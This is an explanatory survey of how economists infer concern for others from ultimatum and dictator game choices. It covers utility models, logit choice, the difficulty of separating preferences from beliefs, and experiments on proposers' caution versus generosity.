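# Inferring concern for others from choices in strategic games

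## The games and the preferences they are meant to measure

Economists and psychologists often study concern for others with small games that people play for real money. In a typical session, the experimenter gives one stranger a sum to divide with another and records the division. But people can choose the same division for different reasons. Someone who hands over half may care about the other person, may expect the other to retaliate against a smaller share, or may have misunderstood the instructions. To infer what that person values, a researcher also has to know what they expected to happen and how consistently they choose.

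Most of this research starts from two games, the ultimatum game and the dictator game.

### Rules and selfish predictions

Suppose the sum is 10 dollars and players can divide it in whole dollars. In the ultimatum game, the proposer offers the responder some part of the 10 dollars. The responder sees the offer and accepts or rejects it. If the responder accepts, each player receives the proposed amount; otherwise, both get nothing. In the dictator game, the dictator divides the 10 dollars and the recipient has no say. In the basic version of each game, the players are anonymous to each other and play once.

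A purely selfish player cares only about getting as much money as possible, so a selfish dictator keeps all 10. The prediction for the ultimatum game uses backward induction, which means solving the last move first and then working back to the earlier one. The responder moves last and, if selfish, accepts any offer of 1 or more, because rejecting it brings 0. A selfish responder is indifferent between accepting and rejecting an offer of 0. The proposer foresees these responses. If the responder would accept 0, the proposer offers 0 and keeps 10. If not, the proposer offers 1 and keeps 9. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), give both solutions and show that only the first remains a solution when money is perfectly divisible, because the proposer could then always reduce a positive offer a little further.

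Game theorists call such a solution a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's plan is the best available at every point where that player might have to move, including points that play never reaches. Nash equilibrium requires only that neither player could gain by changing their own plan while the other's stays the same, and in the ultimatum game every possible split can result from a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the responder plans to reject anything below 5 and the proposer knows this. The proposer does best to offer 5, and the responder accepts without ever having to carry out the threat. Backward induction excludes this outcome, since a selfish responder who received an offer of 3 would accept it.

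The prediction for the proposer needs more assumptions than the prediction for the dictator, because the proposer must be both selfish and confident that the responder is selfish. A selfish proposer who doubts that the responder is selfish has good reason to offer more than 1 dollar, so a high offer contradicts the prediction without showing that the proposer is unselfish. A responder who turns down 2 dollars doesn't have to guess what anyone else will do, so that choice is much harder to reconcile with selfishness.

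### What people do

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, ran the first ultimatum experiment, with sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Falk reports in *Bargaining experiments* that the 21 offers averaged 37 percent of the sum and seven were equal splits. When the players returned a week later, the average fell to 32 percent and responders rejected five of the 21 offers. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, combined 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40 percent and a rejection rate of 16 percent. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, report that responders almost always accept offers of 40 to 50 percent and that acceptance drops quickly towards zero below 20 percent. Of the 875 offers that Fehr and Schmidt tabulate,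 71 percent were between 40 and 50 percent of the sum and about 4 percent were below 20 percent (the cutoff was 25 percent in two of the nine data sets). Even in an Indonesian experiment where the sum equalled three months' income, 57 percent of offers were between 40 and 50 percent. Dictators give less than proposers in the ultimatum game. In the comparison that Falk describes, they most often gave nothing, although some gave about half.

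Inexperience might explain part of this, but behavior changes little over the ten or so rounds that experiments usually allow, according to van Damme, Binmore and colleagues (2014) in *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior*. They also show a computer simulation in which populations of proposers and responders divide 40 dollars and more successful strategies gradually spread. Play began near a split of 7 for the proposer and 33 for the responder, and took some 6,000 rounds to move significantly. It moved slowly because the game has many Nash equilibria, and players who bring a social norm that is already an equilibrium have little to gain by leaving it. An equal split in the laboratory could therefore be a custom from outside it. The same article gives average offers ranging from 26 percent among the Machiguenga of Peru to 57 percent among the Lamalera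 of Indonesia, and customs plausibly differ that much.

### Preference, belief and strategic motive

A preference is a person's ranking of outcomes. It is other-regarding if it depends on what others receive or how they behave, not only on the person's own payoff. A belief is the probability a player assigns to each possible action of another player. A strategic motive is a reason for choosing an action that depends on how others will respond to it, now or later.

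Van Damme and colleagues point out that the axioms of game theory assume that each player cares about which outcome occurs, but not that players care only about their own share. The selfish prediction requires that additional assumption. Fehr and Charness (2024), who surveyed the experimental evidence, conclude that purely self-interested people are a minority.

The dictator has no strategic motive inside the game, because the recipient cannot respond. Dictators may still care what the experimenter thinks of them, but that motive comes from outside the rules. The proposer does have a strategic motive, and it can be strong. Suppose a selfish proposer believes that the responder would accept 2 dollars with probability 0.4 and 4 dollars with probability 0.9. Offering 2 earns 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 on average, and offering 4 earns 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so the proposer offers the extra 2 dollars purely for profit.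 These probabilities are invented, but Güth and Kocher note that, given how often responders actually reject, proposers earn the most by offering about 40 percent or an equal split.

The responder in a one-shot game moves last, so there is no later reaction to influence and no strategic motive. Playing again with the same person creates such a motive, because rejecting one offer may raise the next. The contrast between proposer and dictator is the reason for comparing offers across the two games. *Social preferences across different populations*, by Cochard, Le Gallo and colleagues, makes this comparison with 96 observations of proposers and 144 of dictators.

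### Three utility functions

A utility function assigns higher numbers to outcomes a person likes better. Let x be a player's own money and y the other player's. A selfish player's utility is x.

The simplest other-regarding version is linear altruism:

U = x + λy

Here λ (lambda) is the altruism weight, the value the player puts on one unit of the other's payoff relative to one unit of their own. A player with λ = 0.5 would pay up to 50 cents to give the other person a dollar. A player with a negative λ would pay to make the other person poorer. If the proposer keeps 8 and the responder accepts the other 2, the proposer's utility is 8 + 2λ and the responder's is 2 + 8λ, where each λ is that player's own. If the responder rejects the offer, both get 0.

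An altruistic responder therefore has even more reason to accept a low offer than a selfish responder does. Only a responder with λ below −0.25 would refuse the 2 dollars. The function also fits dictators' choices badly. Each dollar given away lowers the dictator's utility by 1 and raises it by λ, so the dictator keeps everything if λ is below 1 and gives everything away if it is above 1. An equal split is optimal only at λ = 1, where every division is equally good.

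Fehr and Schmidt proposed a function in which people dislike unequal payoffs. For two players it is:

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

The expression max(y − x, 0) is the amount by which the player is behind, or zero if the player is not behind. Its weight α (alpha) measures how much being behind hurts. The last term does the same for being ahead, with weight β (beta). At most one of the two terms is active in any outcome. The model requires that β be no larger than α, so being ahead never hurts more than being behind. It also requires that β be at least 0 and less than 1. At β = 1 a player would throw away a dollar to reduce their own lead, which the authors find implausible. They set no upper limit on α. They think some people enjoy being ahead, which would make β negative, but leave them out because such people have almost no effect on the equilibria in question.

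The 8 to 2 split leaves a gap of 6, so the proposer's utility is 8 − 6β and the responder's is 2 − 6α. Rejection leaves both with nothing and no gap, which gives a utility of 0, so the responder rejects if α is greater than 1/3. More generally, a responder rejects any share of the sum below α/(1 + 2α). This threshold is 30 percent when α = 0.75 and approaches one half as α grows. A dictator gives 5 if β is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. The model does not predict gifts of 2 or 3, and Fehr and Schmidt accept that some dictators' dislike of being ahead is probably not linear.

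The function also takes equality as the standard of fairness. Fehr and Schmidt defend this for the laboratory, where people arrive as equals and get their roles at random. The right comparison is less obvious outside the laboratory. The model has nonetheless become a standard tool. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* covers 145 estimates of α and 144 of β from 40 articles.

Both functions depend only on the final amounts, whereas reciprocity also depends on how the amounts came about. A reciprocal person gives up money to reward kind acts and punish unkind ones. In the version by the economist Matthew Rabin, which Fehr and Schmidt summarise, an act is kind or unkind according to the intention behind it, and people judge the intention by how equitable a distribution the act brings about. The split of 8 to 2 then has no fixed utility for the responder. If the proposer could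 have offered 5 and chose 2, the offer was unkind, and the responder values hurting the proposer in itself. The responder rejects if hurting the proposer is worth more than the 2 dollars. If a lottery picked the split, there is no unkindness to punish, so accepting is worth 2 and rejecting is worth 0. Van Damme and colleagues note that responders do accept a split of 9 to 1 more readily when it results from chance. Accounting for intentions is more realistic but makes the theory harder, because utility now depends on beliefs about intentions as well as on money.

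| Preference | Proposer's utility at 8 to 2 | Responder's utility at 8 to 2 | Responder rejects if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 8 | 2 | never |
| Linear altruism | 8 + 2λ | 2 + 8λ | λ is below −0.25 |
| Inequity aversion | 8 − 6β | 2 − 6α | α is above 1/3 |
| Reciprocity | 8, as there is no earlier act to repay | 2, less any resentment at an unkind offer | repaying the unkindness is worth more than 2 |

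### The strategy method

In ordinary play, the experimenter learns how each responder reacts to only one offer. Few proposers offer 2 dollars or less, so most responders never show what they would do with such an offer. The strategy method avoids this problem by having the responder state a response to every possible offer before seeing the actual one. With 10 dollars, that means eleven responses, one for each offer from 0 to 10. The actual offer then determines which response counts for payment.

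In a shorter variant, responders state only the minimum offer they would accept. This assumes that someone who would accept 3 would also accept any higher offer. Güth and Kocher report that most responders do behave this way, apart from a small number who reject offers of more than half. A single answer puts bounds on α in the Fehr and Schmidt function. A responder who names 3 as the minimum would reject 2, so α is at least 1/3, and would accept 3, so α is at most 0.75.

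But answers given in advance may differ from reactions to a real offer. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that when an experiment uses the strategy method, responders are less willing to accept and proposers offer more. An α estimated from strategy-method answers may be too high for games where responders react to a real offer.

### Logit choice

The calculations so far assume that people always pick the option with the highest utility. Real people are less consistent, and researchers usually allow for this with logit choice, a model in which better actions are chosen more often but not always. The probability of choosing an action a is:

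P(a) = exp(η · U(a)) / sum of exp(η · U(b)) over all available actions b

The parameter η (eta) measures precision. At η = 0 the player chooses at random, and as η grows the player comes closer to always taking the best action. A selfish responder with η = 1 accepts an offer of 5 about 99 percent of the time, an offer of 2 about 88 percent and an offer of 1 about 73 percent. Errors are more frequent when the player loses less by making them, so an imprecise selfish responder rejects low offers more often than high ones, much as someone who dislikes inequality would.

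Carelessness alone cannot explain how often responders reject low offers. A selfish responder does better by accepting any positive offer than by rejecting it, so the model's predicted probability of acceptance is never below one half, whatever the value of η. Actual acceptance rates for offers under 20 percent fall well below that. Güth and Kocher similarly argue that an older theory of mistakes can explain why rejections rise as offers fall, but not why people reject substantial unfair offers so often.

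A model of responders therefore needs both a preference and a precision, and a single rejection rate cannot determine both. An inequity-averse responder with α = 0.5 and η = 1 accepts an offer of 2 about 27 percent of the time, and one with α = 5/12 and η = 2 accepts it exactly as often. Their behavior differs at an offer of 3, which the first accepts about 73 percent of the time and the second about 94 percent.

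## Why one offer fits many combinations of belief and preference

Many combinations of what a proposer values and what the proposer expects lead to the usual offer of 40 to 50 percent.

### An offer of 5 or 2

Suppose a proposer with 10 dollars can offer only 5 or 2. The responder is certain to accept 5, and the proposer believes that the responder would accept 2 with probability p. Offering 5 splits the money equally, so it is worth 5 to both a selfish proposer and an inequity-averse one.

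If a selfish proposer thinks an offer of 2 will be accepted with probability p, making that offer is worth 8p on average. This is less than the 5 from an even split when p is below 0.625, so a selfish proposer who is that pessimistic offers 5. An inequity-averse proposer with the Fehr and Schmidt function values the 8 to 2 split at 8 − 6β, where β measures the dislike of being ahead. If this proposer believes p is 0.9, offering 2 is worth 0.9 × (8 − 6β), or 7.2 − 5.4β, which is less than 5 when β exceeds about 0.41. An offer of 5 can therefore come from a selfish person who fears rejection or from someone who expects 2 to be accepted but dislikes being so far ahead.

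Many other pairs fit too. In general, the proposer offers 5 when β is above (8 − 5/p)/6.

| Believed chance that the responder accepts 2 | The proposer offers 5 if |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | β has any value from 0 up |
| 0.7 | β is above 0.14 |
| 0.8 | β is above 0.29 |
| 0.9 | β is above 0.41 |
| 1 | β is above 0.50 |

An offer of 5 doesn't rule out any single value of β or p, only certain pairs, such as a β of 0.2 with a p of 0.9. In this example, an offer of 2 narrows down the proposer's belief and preference more, because it requires a p of at least 0.625 and a β of at most 0.5.

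Other utility functions can also explain an offer of 5. A linear altruist who believes that p is 0.9 makes this offer if λ is above about 0.69. A careless selfish proposer with the same belief and a logit precision of 0.5 makes it about a quarter of the time.

Collecting more offers of the same kind doesn't resolve the ambiguity. If 700 of 1,000 proposers offer 5, the researcher knows the frequency fairly precisely but still cannot tell how many of the 700 were afraid of rejection. Even unlimited data of this kind would not determine the value of β, a problem econometricians call a failure of identification. A similar ambiguity arises in inverse reinforcement learning, the machine-learning task of inferring an agent's reward function from its behavior.

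### Manski's six proposers

The econometrician Charles Manski pointed out this problem to experimental economists, who had often taken equal splits as evidence of a widespread preference for fairness. In *Identification of decision rules in experiments on simple games* (2002), he argued that researchers cannot separate a proposer's decision rule from the proposer's beliefs using choices alone. He repeats the argument in *Measuring Expectations* (2004) with an example of six types of proposer, who can offer any part of the sum.

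Three of the types are selfish. The other three maximize the product of the two players' payoffs, which Manski describes as a strong form of fairness because both payoffs count equally. Within each group, the three types differ in how they think the chance of acceptance depends on the offer. With 10 dollars to divide, they make these offers:

| Believed chance of acceptance | Selfish proposer offers | Fair proposer offers |
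|---|---|---|
| Rises from 1/2 at an offer of 0 to 1 at an offer of 5 | 2.50 | 5 |
| Rises from 0 at an offer of 0 to 1 at an offer of 5, as offer/(10 − offer) | 5 | 5 |
| Rises from 0 at an offer of 0 to 1 at an offer of 10 | 5 | 6.67 |

The selfish proposer in the bottom row thinks the responder would accept an offer of c with probability c/10. The expected payoff is (10 − c) × c/10, which is highest when c is 5, so this proposer offers half purely for profit. The fair proposer in the same row offers more than half, because a larger offer still improves the chance of acceptance.

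Four of the six types offer an equal split. In the middle row, both the selfish and the fair proposer do, so a researcher who knew their belief exactly still could not tell them apart by their offers. Some experimenters ask proposers about their beliefs, which narrows the possibilities but is not always enough to identify a proposer's preference.

### Assuming that beliefs are correct

Researchers usually handle this problem by assuming that players have rational expectations, meaning that their beliefs match the true probabilities. They then estimate p from responders' actual choices, which leaves only the preference unknown.

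In the 5-or-2 example, suppose that responders in fact accept 2 dollars 90 percent of the time. A researcher who assumes that proposers know this concludes that everyone who offers 5 has a β above 0.41. But a selfish proposer who wrongly thinks the chance is 50 percent also offers 5, so the researcher mistakes this person's pessimism for aversion to inequality.

The assumption is also awkward in principle. Castillo and Cross (2004), in *Inferring decision processes from economic experiments*, object that if an experiment is meant to reveal the distribution of types among the players, assuming rational expectations amounts to assuming that the players already know that distribution. The chance that a stranger accepts 2 dollars depends on how many responders are selfish, how many dislike inequality, and how strongly they dislike it. Proposers with rational expectations would know this before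 the first session, yet researchers run ultimatum experiments partly to find it out.

Manski adds that people forming expectations, like economists, have limited data and need assumptions to draw conclusions from it. Economists often disagree about what their data show, so he finds it "hopelessly optimistic" to suppose that ordinary people's expectations are generally right or nearly right. The standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty does not require accurate expectations either. Its axioms imply that a person acts on some set of probabilities, but do not restrict what those probabilities are.

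Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population using Experimental Decisions*, found substantial gaps between the acceptance rates that Dutch proposers expected in ultimatum games and the actual rates.

### Bounds without correct beliefs

A researcher who gives up the assumption can still use a method that Castillo and Cross propose for simple games of proposal and response. It puts informative bounds on the share of each type, though it generally doesn't determine the exact share.

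Manski's six types show how such bounds arise. Suppose 20 percent of proposers offer 2.50, 70 percent offer 5 and 10 percent offer 6.67 (the percentages are invented). Only selfish types offer 2.50 and only fair types offer 6.67, but either could offer 5. The share of fair proposers must then lie between 10 and 80 percent. This range is wide, but it doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs being accurate.

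Bellemare, Bissonnette and Kröger (2010), in *Bounding Preference Parameters under Different Assumptions About Beliefs*, calculated bounds of this kind from an experiment in which 38 pairs of players played an investment game. The sender and the responder each start with 6 dollars, and the sender either keeps the 6 dollars or invests all of it. The experimenters double any investment and give it to the responder, who then holds 18 dollars and can return any amount. The responder can also give up to 6 dollars to a sender who did not invest. Of the 38 senders, 24 invested. They may have expected a profit, or wanted to benefit the responder or increase the pair's total payoff.

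In the model, senders put a weight m on their own money and get an additional utility θ (theta) from investing, however much comes back. A positive θ represents altruism or a wish to increase the total. The model also includes random errors. Depending on their beliefs, senders could expect to end up with anywhere from 12 dollars less to 12 dollars more by investing than by keeping the money. Given that 63 percent invested, θ can lie anywhere between 0.34 − 12m and 0.34 + 12m.

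This range narrows under the mild assumption that senders expect the responder to return at least as much after an investment as after none. The most they can expect to lose is then 6 dollars, so the upper limit falls to 0.34 + 6m, while the lower limit doesn't change. Assuming correct beliefs would narrow the range to a single θ for each value of m.

Estimates that use senders' stated beliefs put m at 0.117 and θ at 0.57. At that value of m, the bounds on θ with no assumption about beliefs run from about −1.07 to 1.74, and the mild assumption lowers the upper bound to about 1.04. Both ranges include zero, so without better information about beliefs, the decision to invest does not show that senders cared about the responder. The width of the range is also proportional to m, so the more senders care about the money they expect back, the less their choices reveal about any other motive.

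### Testing whether offers are consistent

Weak assumptions can also yield a prediction that proposers might violate. In *Nonparametric Utility Theory in Strategic Settings*, Castillo, Cross and Freer derive one without assuming correct beliefs or a particular utility function.

Preferences are assumed to be quasi-monotone, which means that a person likes any change that increases their own payoff, as long as the other player loses nothing and gains no more than they do. A responder must then prefer getting 4 while the proposer gets 9 to getting 2 while the proposer gets 8. The assumption leaves open whether the responder would also prefer getting 3 while the proposer gets 12 to 2 and 8. The Fehr and Schmidt function satisfies the assumption, as does linear altruism with any λ above −1.

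Castillo and colleagues also restrict beliefs. They assume proposers know that responders have quasi-monotone preferences. If every responder with such preferences would like one proposal at least as much as another, proposers think the first is at least as likely to succeed. Proposers can still badly misjudge a proposal's chance of success.

For any proposal that the proposer likes better than getting nothing, there is a better one nearby that adds a dollar to both players' payoffs. The proposer prefers the new outcome, and every responder likes it at least as much as the old one, so the proposer does not expect a lower chance of acceptance. The proposer can thus rank all proposals much as a shopper ranks baskets of goods, except that this ranking combines how much the proposer likes each outcome with how likely the proposer thinks the responder is to accept it.

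Afriat's 1967 theorem covers rankings of this kind. Someone who uses such a ranking to pick the best option from each of several budgets must satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference. Choosing A when B is affordable reveals that the person likes A at least as much as B, and a chain of such choices can reveal this indirectly. Under the axiom, a person whose choices reveal this preference never chooses B from a budget that would have covered A with money to spare.

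Suppose a proposer has 24 dollars and each dollar for the responder costs the proposer 50 cents. The proposer keeps 20 dollars and gives the responder 8. In a second game, the proposer has 48 dollars and each dollar for the responder costs 2 dollars. This time the proposer keeps 8 and gives 20. The proposer could have made each choice in the other game with money left over, so no single ranking can explain both. Ordinary ultimatum games can't expose such a violation, because giving a dollar always costs a dollar, so the budget lines for different sums never cross.

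The experimenters therefore used nine games with 12 to 72 dollars to divide, in which giving the responder a dollar cost the proposer between 20 cents and 5 dollars. They analyzed the choices of 83 students at Georgetown University, each of whom made decisions as both proposer and responder. As proposers, 69 students never violated the axiom and another nine violated it only by an arbitrarily small amount, for a combined 94 percent. The test was demanding, since about 90 percent of simulated proposers who chose at random failed it.

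As responders, the students each decided on 117 possible offers. For 54 of them, every decision was consistent with quasi-monotone preferences, although 31 of the 54 accepted every offer. Only those 31 fully satisfied a stricter condition, convexity, which implies that a responder who accepts an offer also accepts the same split of a smaller sum. For example, anyone who accepts 4 when the proposer gets 12 must also accept 1 when the proposer gets 3. The Fehr and Schmidt function implies convexity, so none of the students who rejected any offers behaved exactly as the function requires.

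The results show that the proposers made consistent offers, but not how generous the proposers were. In the 5-or-2 example, the selfish pessimist and the inequity-averse optimist both have quasi-monotone preferences and would both satisfy the axiom. Castillo and colleagues note that satisfying the axiom does not prove that a proposer meets all the paper's assumptions, because other preferences can produce equally consistent offers.

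Even an unlimited number of offers in ultimatum games might not show how generous a proposer is. Suppose a selfish proposer believes that the chance of acceptance is one half plus the responder's share of the total, up to a maximum of 1. This proposer ranks offers by multiplying their own payoff by that chance. A second proposer is certain that responders accept every offer but enjoys money less when the responder gets less than half, and their utility equals the same product. Both would make the same offer in every ultimatum game, including 2.50 out of 10 dollars. In a dictator game, the selfish proposer would keep all 10 dollars, while the second would still give 2.50.

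### Changing the other player's payoffs

Another approach is to change the game in a way that should affect a player's beliefs but not their utility. In the University of Toronto working paper *Identification of Biased Beliefs in Games of Incomplete Information Using Experimental Data* (2016), Aguirregabiria and Xie develop this idea for games in which two players simultaneously choose between two actions, 0 and 1. The experimenter keeps one player's payoffs fixed and varies the other's. Under the model, any change in the first player's behavior comes from their beliefs about the other player.

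Let B be the average belief that the other player chooses action 1. Let S be the log odds that the player whose payoffs stay fixed chooses action 1, which is ln(P/(1 − P)) when the probability is P. If choices are logit, then:

S = a + bB

Here a is the advantage of action 1 over action 0 when the other player chooses 0, and b is how much that advantage changes when the other player chooses 1. Both depend only on the player's own payoffs, so they stay the same across games. With three games, a and b cancel out:

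(S₃ − S₁) / (S₂ − S₁) = (B₃ − B₁) / (B₂ − B₁)

The researcher can calculate the left side from choices, and the right side contains only beliefs. If those beliefs are correct, the right side must equal the same ratio calculated from the other player's actual choices.

The paper applies this to a matching pennies experiment by Goeree and Holt, with 25 people in each role. In all three versions, the column player earned 80 cents when the two choices differed and 40 cents when they matched. One of the row player's payoffs varied between versions.

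| Version | Row player chooses 1 | Column player chooses 1 | S for the column player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52% | 52% | 0.08 |
| Row player's payoff is 320 cents | 4% | 84% | 1.66 |
| Row player's payoff is 44 cents | 92% | 20% | −1.39 |

The column players' choices give a ratio of about −0.93, close to the −0.83 that correct beliefs would give. The paper's tests do not reject correct beliefs, but with so few players they could have detected only a large error.

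To get the beliefs and utilities themselves from the ratio, the researcher needs two more restrictions, such as correct beliefs in two of the games. Suppose the column players were right about the 320-cent and 44-cent versions, so that B is 0.04 in the first and 0.92 in the second. Solving the two equations gives about 1.80 for a and −3.46 for b. In the baseline version, where S is 0.08, column players must then have believed that the row player would choose 1 about half the time, close to the actual 52 percent.

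Players did not hold correct beliefs in every game. In a coordination game that the same paper analyzes, they overestimated the chance of coordinating when coordination was difficult and underestimated it when coordination was easy.

The method also requires that behavior change between the games and that individual differences in tastes and beliefs be independent of the payoffs. The researcher must also know how the random part of utility is distributed, or estimate the distribution by adding a randomly chosen reward for one of the actions. A later paper, *Nonparametric Identification of Incomplete Information Discrete Games with Non-equilibrium Behaviors*, estimates that distribution and the payoff function without assuming a particular form for either.

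For research on concern for others, the most restrictive requirement in Aguirregabiria and Xie is that players care only about their own money. Suppose the experimenter in the 5-or-2 game adds 2 dollars to the responder's share of the low offer, making the split 8 to 4. A selfish proposer who switches to the low offer must have become more optimistic about acceptance. But a proposer with a β of 0.5 might switch with no change in belief. At a p of 0.9, this proposer valued the original low offer at 0.9 × (8 − 3) = 4.5, less than the 5 from an equal split. With the smaller gap, the low offer is worth 0.9 × (8 − 2) = 5.4. A researcher who assumed the proposer was selfish would mistake this reaction to a fairer split for a change in belief.

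## Experiments that separate generous offers from cautious ones

The usual ultimatum offer fits many combinations of belief and preference, so researchers have looked for evidence beyond the offers. Some remove the responder's right to reject, some change what the responder can know about the offer, and others ask proposers what they expect.

### Taking away the veto

If fairness were the only reason for generous offers, people would offer as much in the dictator game, where recipients cannot reject the offer, as in the ultimatum game, where they can. Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) tested this in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments* by running both games with and without real money. With real money, the two games produced significantly different outcomes, so fairness alone could not explain the offers. Doubling the sum did not change this. When the experimenters repeated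 the games, the results were similar for both paid games but not for the unpaid ultimatum game.

Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998) report in *Dictator game giving* that each student in the dictator sessions played once, with an anonymous partner in another room, and that the sum was 5 or 10 dollars. In the paid 10-dollar game, 21 percent of dictators gave nothing and 20 percent gave half. The most common gift was 3 dollars.

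Researchers often read the gap between offers in the ultimatum game and gifts in the dictator game as a measure of caution. Suppose students give 3 dollars on average as dictators and offer 4 as proposers. On this reading, the 3 dollars reflect generosity, and the students add the extra dollar to avoid rejection.

The subtraction works only if the effects of generosity and caution add up, and in the Fehr and Schmidt model they don't. Suppose a proposer can offer only 5 or 2 out of 10 dollars, has a β of 0.45 and believes that the responder would accept 2 with probability 0.9. As a dictator, this person values the 8 to 2 split at 8 − 6 × 0.45 = 5.3 and the equal split at 5, so they give 2. As a proposer, they value the low offer at 0.9 × 5.3 = 4.77, so they offer 5. The subtraction attributes the extra 3 dollars entirely to caution. But a selfish proposer with the same belief would offer 2,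 which is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 to them. The first proposer's higher offer therefore depends on both the risk of rejection and their dislike of being ahead.

An experiment by Bolton and Zwick, which Bolton and colleagues summarize, kept the available splits the same and changed only what a rejection did. The first player either split 4 dollars equally or took a larger share, which ranged from 2.20 to 3.80 dollars. One version was an ultimatum game, and the other was an impunity game, in which a responder who rejected the unequal split lost their own share but the first player kept theirs. Each version had ten first players, who played ten rounds, each with a new partner. In the last five rounds, 30 percent of the ultimatum games and all of the impunity games ended with the first player taking the larger share and the responder accepting.

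None of the first players chose the equal split when a rejection couldn't hurt them. The 30 percent leaves out unequal offers that responders rejected, so the 70-point difference overstates how often the veto changed the first player's choice. The impunity players also gave away no more than they had to, while most dictators in Forsythe's study gave something, so how much people give without a veto evidently depends on other details of the game.

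The veto may also change what proposers consider fair. A proposer might feel that someone with a say in the division deserves more than someone who only receives a gift. This proposer would offer more in the ultimatum game even if they were sure the responder would accept anything, so the gap between ultimatum and dictator offers would reflect this different standard of fairness as well as any caution.

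### Age and the size of the gap

The gap between ultimatum offers and dictator gifts also depends on who is playing. In Hamilton, in rural Missouri, nearly all the adults who played as dictators gave away half of about $50, according to the Russell Sage Foundation. A gap could appear there only if proposers offered more than half. *Psychological Traces of China's Socio-Economic Reforms in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* compares Chinese age groups. The oldest group gave an average of 44 percent as dictators and offered about 8 percentage points more as proposers.

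*Aging and wisdom*, a review of research on older people's decisions, cites a meta-analysis of 129 dictator experiments in which elderly dictators always gave something and almost always gave at least half. It also mentions two later studies that found no significant relationship between age and giving. Kettner and Waichman (2016) found that elderly dictators gave more than a standard student sample, but not more than students who had never taken part in an economic experiment. Some of the apparent effect of age may therefore come from students' experience with these games.

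Older people may also think less strategically. Matsumoto, Yamagishi and colleagues studied 408 non-student Tokyo residents aged 20 to 59 in *Prosocial Behavior Increases with Age across Five Economic Games* (2016). Prosocial behavior increased with age in all five games, while the belief that manipulating others is a wise way to succeed declined.

Still, older proposers may fear rejection even if there is no gap between their ultimatum and dictator offers. Someone who gives half as a dictator has little reason to offer more as a proposer, even if they think a low offer would very likely be rejected. The gap can also be small because responders rarely reject anything. Henrich and Henrich, in *Fairness Without Punishment*, report that most of the villagers they tested on Yasawa Island in Fiji accepted offers of zero, so a well-informed proposer there has little to fear. Higher offers alone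 don't show how much caution matters either. Cochard and colleagues note that in small-scale societies, exposure to markets goes with higher offers in both games, so it is unclear whether fairness explains more or less of the ultimatum offers there.

### Changing what the responder can know

Experimenters can also leave the veto in place but make the responder less likely to use it. A responder who doesn't know how much money there is to divide can't tell whether 3 dollars is a fair offer. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Social comparisons in ultimatum bargaining*, found that offers and rejections both increase when responders know the sum. The responder's knowledge doesn't change the amounts in any split, so a proposer who cared only about those amounts and didn't fear rejection would make the same offer either way.

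Overgaauw, Güroğlu and Crone (2012) used hidden coins for a similar purpose in *Fairness Considerations When I Know More than You Do*. Their proposers were 22 young adults and 79 children aged 8 to 13. In one condition, the proposer divided 10 coins, but the responder could see only 8. A proposer who wanted an equal division would offer 5, while one who wanted only to look fair could offer 4 and keep 6. Participants of all ages showed strategic intentions.

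In *Preference and strategy in proposer's prosocial giving in the ultimatum game*, Inaba, Inoue and colleagues (2018) hid the proposer's intention instead. They had 121 students at Hokkaido University in Japan divide 1,000 yen (about $8.50) in several games. The students first played a dictator game, a standard ultimatum game and an ultimatum game in which a lottery chose the offer. In the final, ambiguous game, they chose their offers knowing that a lottery would replace half of them and that responders couldn't tell which. Each student played both roles and, as a responder, stated the minimum they would accept. Afterwards, the students estimated how many others would reject a 200-yen offer.

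| Game | Average offer or gift | Average minimum acceptable offer | Expected rejections of 200 yen | Actual rejections of 200 yen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 271 yen | none | none | none |
| Standard ultimatum | 403 yen | 264 yen | 45% | 57% |
| Ambiguous ultimatum | 355 yen | 182 yen | 31% | 32% |

In the ambiguous game, where a low offer might have come from a lottery, responders were much more willing to accept one, and proposers offered 48 yen less. Inaba and colleagues consider two explanations. One is strategic, that proposers offered less because they expected fewer rejections. The other is based on preferences, that people have an intuitive drive to be fair, which proposers suppressed more in the ambiguous game.

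Both accounts predict lower offers, but only the strategy account predicts that the students whose expected rejection rate fell the most would reduce their offers the most. The two changes were almost uncorrelated (0.01). The change in offers was also unrelated to the change in students' own minimum acceptable offers (a correlation of −0.09). Offers in the ambiguous game were more closely related to the minimum that students had set in the standard game (0.41) than to the one they set in the ambiguous game (0.17). Inaba and colleagues conclude that the data favor the preference account.

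The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak, though. If every student had expected 14 points fewer rejections and offered 48 yen less as a result, the two changes would show no correlation even though one caused the other. Expectations did vary, but the study measured them roughly. Students earned nothing for accuracy, answered in steps of 10 points and estimated rejections only for an offer of 200 yen, whereas a proposer deciding between 300 and 400 yen needs to know how many responders would reject 300. Such errors pull any real correlation towards zero, and even without them, a correlation of 0.01 among 121 people is compatible with a true value of almost 0.2. Inaba and colleagues also acknowledge that all the students played the games in the same order, so the minimum they set in the standard game may have stayed in their minds.

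The students also took a three-question test of whether they could resist an obvious but wrong answer. The strategy account predicts that high scorers offer more as proposers, because they resist the temptation to take too much. The preference account predicts that they give less as dictators, because they resist the impulse to share. High scorers did give less as dictators (a correlation of −0.29), but they did not offer more as proposers (−0.18), which counts against the strategy account's prediction. The second correlation only narrowly missed statistical significance, so high and low scorers may still differ in what they offer. The preference account also allows for caution, since it assumes that people who suppress their generosity still offer the minimum they think the responder will accept.

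### Asking proposers what they expect

Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, measured beliefs more thoroughly. In March 2004, they ran both games with members of a Dutch internet panel representative of the general population. Their data cover 377 proposers and 335 responders in the ultimatum game and 260 dictators. Each pair had 10 euros to divide. None of the eight possible splits was equal, so the fairest options were to give 4.50 or 5.50 euros. On average, proposers offered about 50 percent of the sum and dictators gave about 44 percent, a smaller gap than among the Japanese students.

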